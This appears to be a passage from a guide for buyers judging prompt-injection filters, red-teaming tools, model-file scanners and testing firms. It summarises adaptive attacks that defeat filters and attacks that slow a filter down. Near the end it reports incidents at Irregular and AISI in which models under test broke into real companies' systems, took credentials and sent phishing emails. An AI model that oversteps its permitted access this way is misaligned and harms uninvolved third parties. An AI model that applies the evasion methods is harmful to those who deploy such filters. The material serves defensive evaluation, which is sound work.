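A trial on the shop's own mail shows how a filter treats honest customers, who don't write their emails with a filter in mind. But a thief might send an email, see it fail and try another version. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs and revises against a particular defence. Filters that stop nearly everything on a fixed list of attacks often do very badly against adaptive ones.

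### Why a list of old attacks is too easy

Most test lists consist of prompts that people wrote to fool some earlier language model. Schulhoff points out that these people weren't trying to get past the filter under test, so the filter looks better than it is. Hiding the list from the vendor prevents contamination but doesn't solve this problem. A secret list of 300 new attacks still contains only first attempts. If the filter stops 297 of them, the tester doesn't know what the attackers would have tried next.

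Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers at the network company Cisco held long conversations with well-known models and found that none had completely safe built-in safeguards. They complained that most safety tests use single prompts, while real attackers rephrase a refused request and escalate gradually. Cisco sells security products, but at least one developer has made a similar point about its own tests. In a recent system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model, it warned that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, quotes this warning.

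Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. They published many defences against the tiny changes that make a network mislabel a photograph, and other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why some weak defences had looked strong. These defences hid the direction in which the attack software should change each pixel, so the standard attack failed, but an attacker who found the direction another way could fool the network as easily as before. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when developers generated fresh attacks throughout training, and then only against the kind of attack used in training. They think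 researchers who work on language models have overlooked this history, and that tests of defences are now worse than they were for images a decade ago.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. The researchers used four methods: calculations on the model's internals, a program that learns from rewards, a program that searches for better wording, and human attackers. Each method involves proposing an attack, measuring how well it works, keeping the most promising versions and revising them.

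For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. These succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. One model trained to resist injections had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but the search program succeeded against it in 96 per cent of cases. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat all 40 challenges.

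The researchers tested the four filters with the search program and the contest. They ran the program on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent with tools reads text that an attacker has planted. The program could try up to 800 versions of an attack in each scenario. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so it had to get past the filter and also work on the model. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

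| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's stock attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The success rates are percentages of scenarios, not of tries, and the medians leave out scenarios in which the program never succeeded. Model Armor is a commercial Google product, and six of the 14 researchers work for Google DeepMind, so the team had no obvious reason to make the product look bad.

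PIGuard had the best result in the tests by Waibl and colleagues, with a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent on public collections. It is the best filter here too, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Its low false alarm rate evidently didn't carry over to the text that these agents read. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether it would resist attacks as well if someone adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms.

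The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and no filter, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. PIGuard reduced this to 49 per cent and Model Armor to 56, while PromptGuard made no difference. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates will have changed.

The study excludes defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of these scenarios.

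### How closely the test resembles a thief

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of computers can break it in a day. The assumption mattered little for the filters, because the search program typically needed a few dozen tries and rarely gained much after 100 to 200. Each try required one language model to write a new version and another to grade the result, but a thief could probably afford that.

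Their assumption about feedback favored the attacker more. After every try, the program received the filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could detect when a change had helped even if the filter still blocked the attack. Someone who emails the shop gets only a refund, a reply or no response. The success rates in the table may therefore be too high for a closed product that reveals no scores.

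But a thief can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download Protect AI's filter, PromptGuard or PIGuard, and a thief might open an account with the vendor of a commercial filter. The contest is also evidence that attackers can succeed without the score. The contestants didn't know that filters might be in use, yet they found hundreds of attacks that worked. They had one advantage over a thief, because they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use.

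Neither test penalized attackers for failed attempts. The shop, however, could treat several flagged emails about the same order as a warning and send that customer's later claims to a clerk. A thief who needed 46 tries would then have to use many names and orders, or find the right wording before sending anything. These obstacles come from how the shop responds to flagged emails, so a test of the filter alone won't measure them.

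### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a filter blocks each attempt with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

If a filter blocks 99 per cent of attacks, a thief who makes 100 attempts has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent, of getting at least one through. The thief has an even chance after 69 attempts. If the filter blocks 99.9 per cent instead, the thief needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63 per cent chance. That means sending ten times as many emails, which costs very little.

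Real attempts aren't fully independent. A filter usually gives the same email the same score each time, so a thief gains nothing by resending a blocked email. Thieves also differ in skill. Suppose half of them succeed on 2 per cent of their attempts and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts each, only 43 per cent of the thieves will have succeeded at least once. But thieves who learn from their failures are more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

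Repetition can help an attacker against the model itself, because its output varies from run to run. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested this by running 174 prompts twice each on a small open model, and found the results close to independent. It estimates that an attacker who sent the same prompt ten times would succeed at least once in about 94 per cent of cases, slightly less often than independence would imply. Two runs of each prompt on a model this easy to fool are weak evidence about 100 attempts on a better one. Success also depended heavily on wording. One style of attack worked half the time and another only 4 per cent of the time, so an attacker would do better to change approach than to resend the same prompt.

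A much larger contest provides success rates per attempt for stronger models. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a paper from Meta and Gray Swan, report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and equally good, the formula would give these chances of at least one success:

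| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

The later columns are rough because the contestants' skills and the scenarios' difficulty varied, but they help to reconcile two figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts, while Nasr and colleagues report success in 100 per cent of scenarios for the same model without a filter, because their program could make repeated attempts. A buyer should therefore ask how many attempts each attacker had.

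Tests in which no attack succeeds need similar care. Suppose a vendor reports that none of 300 attacks got through. If the true success rate per attack is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 1 per cent, so the vendor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the bound is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a success. (The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3 per cent, because it leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end.)

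If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a thief who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter could block all 300 attacks in a test and still be weak enough that such a thief would probably beat it. To show that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5 per cent, the vendor would need about 5,800 trials with no successes.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. With PIGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stock attack failed in all 80 scenarios, so the formula gives a success rate below 3.7 per cent for that attack. The adaptive attack succeeded in 71 per cent of the same scenarios, which more trials with the stock attack would not have revealed.

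### Changing the terms of the shop's test

Under the shop's restated claim, the tester may revise each of 300 attacks up to 50 times. When the search program beat PIGuard, it needed more than 46 tries about half the time, so a limit of 50 would have missed nearly half of its successes. A limit of 200 would be safer, and the shop can keep the total at 15,000 tries by testing 75 attacks instead of 300. The result would be less precise, since a filter that stopped all 75 might still let through up to 4 per cent of such attacks, but it would apply to a more realistic attacker. The 75 attacks should also differ in substance, a goal that *AutoPI* sets for attack software.

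The claim requires the filter to stop 99 per cent of attacks. None of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested came close to that, even with the stronger of the two models behind it. The shop should expect every vendor to fail, so it should also ask for the share of attacks that had succeeded after 1, 10, 50 and 200 tries. It could then compare filters and estimate how much work a thief would need to get past each one.

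The tester could also run the attacks twice, once seeing only what a customer would see and once also seeing the filter's scores. If the filter does much better in the first run, the shop has a reason to keep the name of its filter secret. It shouldn't rely on that secrecy for long, because a thief may learn the name from a job advertisement or the vendor's list of customers.

Tests should use human attackers as well as software. In 29 scenarios attacked by both human contestants and a search program, the contestants as a group eventually succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, since there were often hundreds of them and the program had a single run. Of the three contestants who attempted every scenario, one did better than the program, with 75 per cent, and two did worse. A single hired tester may therefore find less than good software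 would.

The shop's tester should check every apparently successful attack by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did for every attack they reported. They found that their learning program sometimes got high scores without achieving the attack's goal.

### What Vassilev's proof establishes

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) offers a mathematical proof that a vendor can't eliminate all of a filter's weaknesses by repairing each one that such a test reveals. Vassilev based his statement to Goldman, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt, on this proof. It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

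Let $x$ be a hostile prompt and $n$ a large number, and consider this statement:

> $T$: every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.

Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many hostile prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. So $T$ is true for infinitely many hostile prompts.

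Suppose that a checker, Vassilev's term for any guardrail, could verify a proof of $T$ for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that goes through all hostile prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of $T$ for some $x$, and then outputs that $x$. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits when $n$ is a million. For large enough $n$, the program is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This contradiction means that the checker can never verify $T$, although $T$ is true.

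Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. This step is open to question, because $T$ is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without measuring that. If the shop used a filter whose only rule was "block every email", no hostile email would get past it. The conclusion therefore needs a further condition, such as that the filter must let ordinary emails through and can't always distinguish them from hostile ones. That condition is plausible, and Vassilev gives many examples of how ambiguous language defeats filters, but his proof doesn't use it. The evidence from attacks supports his conclusion better than the theorem does.

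Real models limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev has a second theorem for this case. He adds that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all.

Even if his conclusion is right, a buyer can't tell from it how difficult an attack would be. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it. A thief who tries one a second will open a four-digit lock in less than three hours, but might need about three trillion years for twenty digits. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to carry out an attack. In a June 2026 statement, NIST quotes him as saying that the goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. He adds a constant search for new attacks to the updates and recovery plans that he recommended to Goldman.

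A buyer should therefore ask how much effort a filter adds for an attacker. The filters in the table added only a little. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before a success rose from 13 without a filter to between 21 and 46 with one.

Another proof does account for computing time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that take a known amount of time to solve no matter how many computers someone uses. Under this assumption, one can construct a language model and a set of hostile prompts that no filter can tell from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Roughly speaking, the model has time to solve the puzzle that hides the request, but the filter doesn't. The paper notes that the constructed model may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem doesn't show that the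 model behind the refund assistant has this weakness. The theorem also leaves open whether a filter that uses as much computation as the model could do better.

### Are filters worth having?

Schulhoff writes that filters "don't protect you" and probably make their owners overconfident. He also says filters don't deter attackers, because participants in his contests kept trying until they got through, even when a filter slowed them down.

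The usual reply is that filters stop careless attackers, who may be the majority. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters a useful but limited part of a defence because they are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Schulhoff is one of the paper's main contributors, so he has also endorsed this milder view.

The contests are weak evidence about whether filters deter thieves. People enter a contest because they want to break things, and the participants were competing for prizes. A thief who wants $80 may give up after five failures and try another shop, though one with software that writes and sends the emails has little reason to stop.

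The table shows how well filters stopped a crude attack. AgentDojo's stock attack is public, and nobody had revised it to get past a filter. It succeeded in 30 per cent of scenarios without a filter, 28 per cent with Model Armor and 26 per cent with PromptGuard. Protect AI's filter cut the rate by half and PIGuard cut it to zero, but both also greatly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. This is only one style of attack, and the filters may do better against others, but a buyer can't assume that a filter stops even simple attacks.

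The dispute is partly about which losses matter. The shop loses $160 a day to two successful emails. If PIGuard caught 92 per cent of such emails, as it did in the tests by Waibl and colleagues, it would save the shop about $54,000 a year as long as the thieves didn't adapt. But a single thief who found an email that worked could take $80,000 in a morning, about a year and a half of those savings. The filter would therefore be worth having for the everyday losses but would give little protection against the large one. If having a filter led the shop to let the assistant pay larger refunds, the shop could end up worse off than without one, which is the danger in the overconfidence that Schulhoff describes.

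*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research group Talos, offers some evidence on how many real attackers are careless. Talos collected records of what hackers and other users had typed to AI models, and found no sophisticated tricks for getting round the models' refusals. Most of the time, people claimed to have permission for what they were asking, and the model complied.

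Some refusals held. One model kept objecting to a man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, but only after writing the basic attack software for him. Another refused to help look for weaknesses in an app, and the attacker switched to a model without such restrictions.

The Talos report gives no success rates, and its sample probably makes attackers look cruder than they are. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed these records online by accident, so the sample likely leaves out the most careful hackers. The Talos report also concerns refusals built into models, not filters that companies buy. The hackers it studied wanted help with their own projects and could switch to another model, but a thief who wants the shop's money has to get it from the shop's assistant.

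With those limits, the report supports one part of the reply to Schulhoff, that many attackers are unsophisticated. It gives less support to the idea that filters will therefore stop them. A false claim to have permission or to have returned a parcel looks like an ordinary sentence. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected also looked harmless, and the researchers write that filters could catch these only by flagging many more honest messages.

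Filters already block some honest users. Cisco Talos's *The story behind the intelligence*, from September 2026, reports that models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate security work, which it calls a "safety penalty". During a breach in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the main model its staff used refused to analyse the evidence. In Talos's records, criminals often got help by claiming to have permission, while people with a genuine emergency were refused.

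The evidence fits the paper's milder view better than Schulhoff's slogan. A filter can reduce losses to attackers who don't adapt, if a trial shows that it catches them without troubling too many customers. It is a poor choice as the only protection against a loss that a company can't accept even once.

### Attacks on the filter itself

A filter also gives attackers something new to attack. Some recent filters are language models that write an analysis before they give a verdict. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted in a document can make such a filter write 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In tests with complete agents, the delay grew by a factor of up to 148. Attacks developed on one open filter model also worked with eight other models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

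If the shop's filter normally took two seconds, a delay 148 times as long would last nearly five minutes. One such email would do little harm, but a few hundred could hold up everyone else's. Zhou and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, a time limit, creates a dilemma. If the software lets an email through when time runs out, the thief has found a way past the filter. If it blocks the email, the thief can use up the filter's capacity until honest customers' emails time out too.

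More capable models don't necessarily help, since some followed the planted text more closely and took even longer. A filter that only computes a score, as PIGuard does, writes no analysis for an attacker to prolong. Refunds can also wait until tomorrow, unlike the work of many agents, so the shop can pass any email that exceeds the time limit to a clerk and limit how many emails from one sender the filter will process in an hour.

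## Judging automated red teaming, model scanners and testing firms

A tester can count a filter's failures because the filter either stops a hostile email or lets it through. Attack software, model scanners and testing firms only give the shop a list of findings. The shop has to work out whether the findings are true, whether they matter and how much the list leaves out.

### How automated red teaming works

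An automated red-teaming tool has three parts. A generator supplies attacks, a target (the model or application under test) responds to them, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) found this design in all four open-source tools it compared: Garak (associated with Nvidia), PyRIT (Microsoft), CyberSecEval (Meta) and Giskard (from a company of the same name). The paper calls them vulnerability scanners, but they attack a running model, whereas a model scanner inspects a file.

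Garak mostly sends attacks from a stored collection, and its judges search the replies for particular words. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, recommends it for security staff who know little about machine learning. Garak confusingly calls the target a "generator" and the attacks "probes". PyRIT has a language model write the attacks, and it can keep a conversation going until a second model decides the attack has worked. Giskard asks the user to describe the application. One language model then drafts requirements for it, and another writes attacks to break them.

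CyberSecEval mainly tests models that write code, so it would be of little use for the refund assistant. Brokman and colleagues recommend that a company with a single product choose a tool it can adapt, such as PyRIT or Giskard, over a large ready-made collection like Garak's.

### Why a long list of successes says little

Schulhoff says that more than 2,000 automated red-teaming systems exist and that nearly all of them work against any model or defence. If so, the shop could predict the result before running the tool. In terms of probability,

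$$\frac{\Pr(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{findings})}{\Pr(\text{harmless} \mid \text{findings})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{findings} \mid \text{dangerous})}{\Pr(\text{findings} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{dangerous})}{\Pr(\text{harmless})}.$$

If the tool finds successful attacks on dangerous and harmless applications alike, the first fraction on the right is about 1, so the test barely changes the odds that this application is dangerous.

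Schulhoff describes a sales cycle in which such findings alarm an executive into buying a filter that the vendor says will catch almost all attacks. He admits this account is somewhat speculative, and he doesn't say how many companies bought a filter this way. But he also predicts that a vendor's attack software will break the vendor's own filter, and the shop can ask to see that test before it signs anything. The vendor's claim is false if the filter breaks, but the shop still needs an outside tester if it holds, because the vendor may have trained the filter on the same attacks.

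Success rates can be more useful to a buyer than a list, since some models are much harder to attack than others. But the rate depends heavily on the tool. Brokman and colleagues ran the four tools against the same four models in 2024. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that each tool counted as successful.

| Tool | Number of prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
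|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73 | 39 | 59 | 55 |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51 | 45 | 47 | 49 |
| Giskard | 90 | 57 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 9 |

Garak's figure for GPT-4o is six times PyRIT's. The weakest model also depends on the tool, since PyRIT had the most success against Mistral Small and the other three had the most against Command R. The models and tools have changed since then, but a vendor can still make an assistant look safe or unsafe by choosing a different tool. To compare two models, or the same assistant before and after a change, the shop should use one version of one tool with the same settings.

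### When the judge is wrong

Part of the disagreement comes from the judges. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' results. Garak had the largest margin of error, 26 per cent, which they equate with an error rate of 37 per cent in detecting successful attacks. Garak had reported a success rate of 23 per cent in that test, so the margin was larger than the result.

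Judges that match words make crude mistakes. One classed a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had said it was willing to write unethical content. Another missed a success because the reply lacked a colon. Judges built from language models fail in other ways. One detected harmful information in half of a reply but passed the whole reply because the other half was a refusal. In another case, a language model invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, and the judge then marked a good refusal as a failure.

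Brokman and colleagues conclude that PyRIT's judges were the most reliable, but some of their figures look like misprints. They give margins of error of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent on two of the models for PyRIT's 20 conversational attacks, yet a single wrong verdict out of 20 would be 5 per cent. The ranking of the judges is therefore less certain than the finding that they all made mistakes.

False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose a tool sends the refund assistant 1,000 attacks and 20 of them work. The judge misses 37 per cent of the successes and wrongly counts 5 per cent of the failures as successes. It will report about 62 successful attacks, of which 49 are false, and it will leave out seven real ones. If $r$ is the reported success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it counts as successes, the true rate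 is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0616 - 0.05}{0.63 - 0.05} = 0.02.$$

When successes are rare, a small error in $f$ can cause a large error in the corrected rate. If the shop believed $f$ was 4 per cent instead of 5, it would get 3.7 per cent, nearly double the true rate.

The shop can easily check a judge by replacing the assistant with a dummy program. Any attack reported as a success is a false positive if the program politely refuses every request, and any attack reported as a failure is a miss if the program agrees to every request. Real replies are often more ambiguous, so two people should also label a few hundred of them.

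For the harms at the top of the shop's ranking, the tool may not need to interpret the assistant's reply, because the payment log will show whether the assistant ordered a payment that the customer wasn't owed. A tool that can only read replies will miss cases where the assistant refuses a refund and then pays it.

### What a useful finding contains

The shop could ask for findings in this form:

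> In 6 of 50 runs, hostile text in the gift message made the assistant pay $80 to an account unconnected with the order. The payment tool now pays only the card used for the order. It rejected every request the tester made to pay other accounts.

This finding describes a harm to the shop and concerns the application its customers use, neither of which is true of a screenshot of the underlying model writing hate speech.

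It also shows how often the attack works. Six of 50 runs succeeded, so the true success rate is probably between 6 and 24 per cent, and a thief would need only a few emails. Without the rate, the shop couldn't tell this flaw from one that works once in 5,000 attempts.

Lastly, the shop can check the repair. Suppose the developers had instead added a sentence to the standing instructions telling the assistant to ignore hostile text. Even if the attack then failed 50 times out of 50, it might still work up to 6 per cent of the time, and someone could reword it. Schulhoff calls such instructions the worst of all defences and says they did not work at all in his 2023 competition. Blocking the tester's exact email would be just as weak, although the assistant would then pass the same test every time. A programmer can test a rule in the payment tool by calling the tool directly, because the rule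 is ordinary code.

### Estimating what a tool misses

A list of findings doesn't show how many flaws were missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch lets them estimate the total. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many bugs their reviewers missed.

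Suppose one tool finds 30 flaws in the refund assistant and another finds 24, with 12 flaws on both lists. The second tool found 12 of the first tool's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, its 24 findings imply a total of 60:

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60.$$

Together the tools found $30 + 24 - 12 = 42$ different flaws, so an estimated 18 remain unseen. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. A standard 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the number unseen could be anything from almost none to 33.

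The method assumes that the tools work independently, but many of them copy attacks from the same research papers. Garak and PyRIT, for example, both include the same published method that computes attacks from a model's internals. Shared attacks find the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If 20 flaws were on both lists instead of 12, the formula would give 36 flaws in all, with only two unseen. Flaws that any tool could find also make the estimate too low. The shop would get a better estimate by comparing a tool with a human tester, or with another tool that works very differently.

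False findings make the estimate too high, because the same mistake seldom appears on both lists. If six of the first tool's findings and four of the second's were false, and none of these were among the 12 in common, the corrected estimate would be $24 \times 20 / 12 = 40$. So someone has to check the findings by hand first, and count flaws rather than prompts, since thirty successful emails may all exploit the missing limit on refunds. If neither tool can write to the gift message, the estimate will not include flaws there.

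Planting faults gives a more direct answer. The shop makes a copy of the assistant, adds ten faults to it and sees how many the testing tool finds. One fault might let anyone who asks open any customer's record through the lookup tool. Another might make the assistant follow instructions in the courier's delivery notes. If the testing tool finds seven of the ten, its detection rate for faults of this sort is probably between 40 and 89 per cent. That's a wide range, but a vendor who finds only two of the ten has a serious problem. The method's main weakness is that the shop can only plant faults it has thought of. It can partly make up for this by asking someone who didn't build the assistant to choose them.

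The same copy can test for false alarms. If ordinary code in the copy blocks every payment, any report of a successful theft must be wrong.

### Scanners for model files

Model files in Python's pickle format can run hidden code when loaded. The format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and the loading program carries them out. Some instructions call a function by name, which developers use to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer.

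A model scanner reads the instructions in a model file without carrying them out and lists the functions they would call. Some scanners flag a file if it calls any function on a list of dangerous ones. They miss any dangerous function that their makers left off the list, and Python and its add-on libraries contain many thousands of functions. Other scanners flag a file if it calls any function that isn't on a list of permitted ones. They miss less, but raise a false alarm when a harmless model uses an unusual library. A buyer should ask which kind of list the product uses, how often the vendor updates it, and what the product does with a file it can't read. A damaged file may still be dangerous, because the loading program can carry out the first instructions before it reaches the damage. The company should treat such a file as flagged.

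A company can measure a scanner's false alarms by running it on model files the company already trusts. With 2,000 files, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent would mean 40 investigations. To measure misses, its engineers can make test files that call a harmless function when loaded, such as one that writes a line in a log, and hide the call in several ways. They shouldn't show these files to the vendor beforehand.

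This test doesn't cover backdoors in a model's parameters, which involve no suspicious function. A vendor who claims to detect those should have to find them in a set of models, some with planted backdoors and some without. Before buying a scanner, the company should check how many of its models come in formats that store only numbers, because those files have no instructions to scan.

### What happened at Irregular

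A testing firm supplies people as well as software, and it often needs access to the customer's systems. In 2026, accidents at one such firm led to break-ins at companies uninvolved in the tests. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests models for their developers before release. One of its tests simulated a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company's database.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a name for the simulated company and checked it, but missed that it matched a real internet domain. The firm also left internet access on by mistake. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models attacked the real domain. Their actions included extracting credentials and getting into a production database.

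The developers disclosed their incidents separately, starting with Anthropic on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, as reported in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Google did not disclose its case until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had learned of it. Google's statements appear in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

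| Company | What it has confirmed | What rests on other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models got into the real systems of three organisations | |
| OpenAI | A model exploited a real website that shared its name with the test's target, and used credentials it had found | The harm did not go beyond the site's own data, according to Irregular's investigation |
| Meta | A model with accidental internet access exploited a vulnerability in another company's service | The model changed that company's internal system, according to The Information as cited by Gold |
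| Google | Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, and stopped each time | It guessed a password in one case and found published credentials in the other two, according to the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Irregular | It left internet access on by mistake, and the four developers' incidents had the same cause | It and the developers had not fully agreed on the test procedures, according to Sabin's unnamed source |

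Gold names Meta's model as Muse Spark, while Hamit notes that Meta's statement identified neither the model nor the victim. The Irish Times also links Irregular to the July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI says the two incidents were separate.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single misconfigured environment indicates a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four independent developers losing control of their models would be evidence about what models can do. The confirmed facts mostly support this reading. OpenAI says its models had been told they had no internet access, and Irregular says the models mistook the real site for part of the exercise.

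But Irregular's own account is incomplete. It describes one matching domain and one site with a similar name, while Google alone has confirmed three victims. Irregular also said the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action". *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's statement that one of its models went to "extensive lengths" to publish a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

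Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, he says the firm solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He must mean the day somebody noticed the problem, because Gemini's break-ins took place in May and Irregular told the developers in late July.

Irregular attributes the delay partly to the incidents' rarity. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and monitoring tools flag almost everything a model does in a hacking test. But the firm runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 simulations would have a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one incident.

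### Choosing a testing firm

The shop's tester would attack a refund assistant, not try to take over a network, but a careless test could still pay out real money or send hostile emails to real customers. Gray Swan recommends testing in a replica of the customer's whole environment, a service it also sells. The shop can build a replica with invented customers and a payment tool that connects to no bank. The invented customers' email addresses can end in ".example", which the internet's standards body has reserved so that nobody can own it. Telling the model that it is offline doesn't contain it, as OpenAI's case shows. The network has to block outside connections, and someone should test the block by trying to make one before the test begins.

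Monitoring limits the damage if the block fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident in July, in a test for which it had deliberately turned on internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That was much faster than at Irregular, but Martin reports that one of Anthropic's models had already sent phishing emails to real software developers. AISI paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

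The two sides should also write down the scope. OpenAI notes that nobody had told AISI's agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet. The shop's document should specify which tools and inputs the tester may attack, including the gift message, what to do with any real customer's data, and when to stop. In its best-practice guide for outside evaluators, an international network of government institutes covers an evaluation's purpose before its design (NAAIMES, 2026). Deciding the purpose first would keep the shop from paying for a standard set of jailbreaks when it wants to know whether strangers can get refunds. The shop should also allow enough time for the tests. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set.

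Mistakes in the test environment can also make the results wrong. For example, a model mistakenly given internet access may solve a problem that it couldn't have solved offline. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests asking whether the testing firm could tell a customer, months later, which runs used a faulty configuration. To do that, the firm needs a record of the version and settings used in every run.

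A tester's independence depends partly on who pays. A tester who also sells filters gains from alarming results, while one hired by the filter's vendor gains from reassuring ones. The shop should therefore hire the tester itself, pay a fee that doesn't depend on the number of findings, and receive the full report directly.

A firm with many customers may also have reasons to keep quiet. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the flaw had affected any other clients, although it says it had told all the relevant developers in late July. The public learned of Google's involvement six weeks later. According to The Irish Times, Google told the *Guardian* that it hadn't thought disclosure necessary because its model had done no damage. The shop's contract should require the firm to report any fault in shared equipment that may have affected the shop's tests, even if another customer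 found it. The contract should also settle who pays if a test harms an outsider. Martin asked Irregular and three of the developers whether any victims were considering legal action, and none of them answered.

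## Weighing benchmarks, certificates and expert opinion

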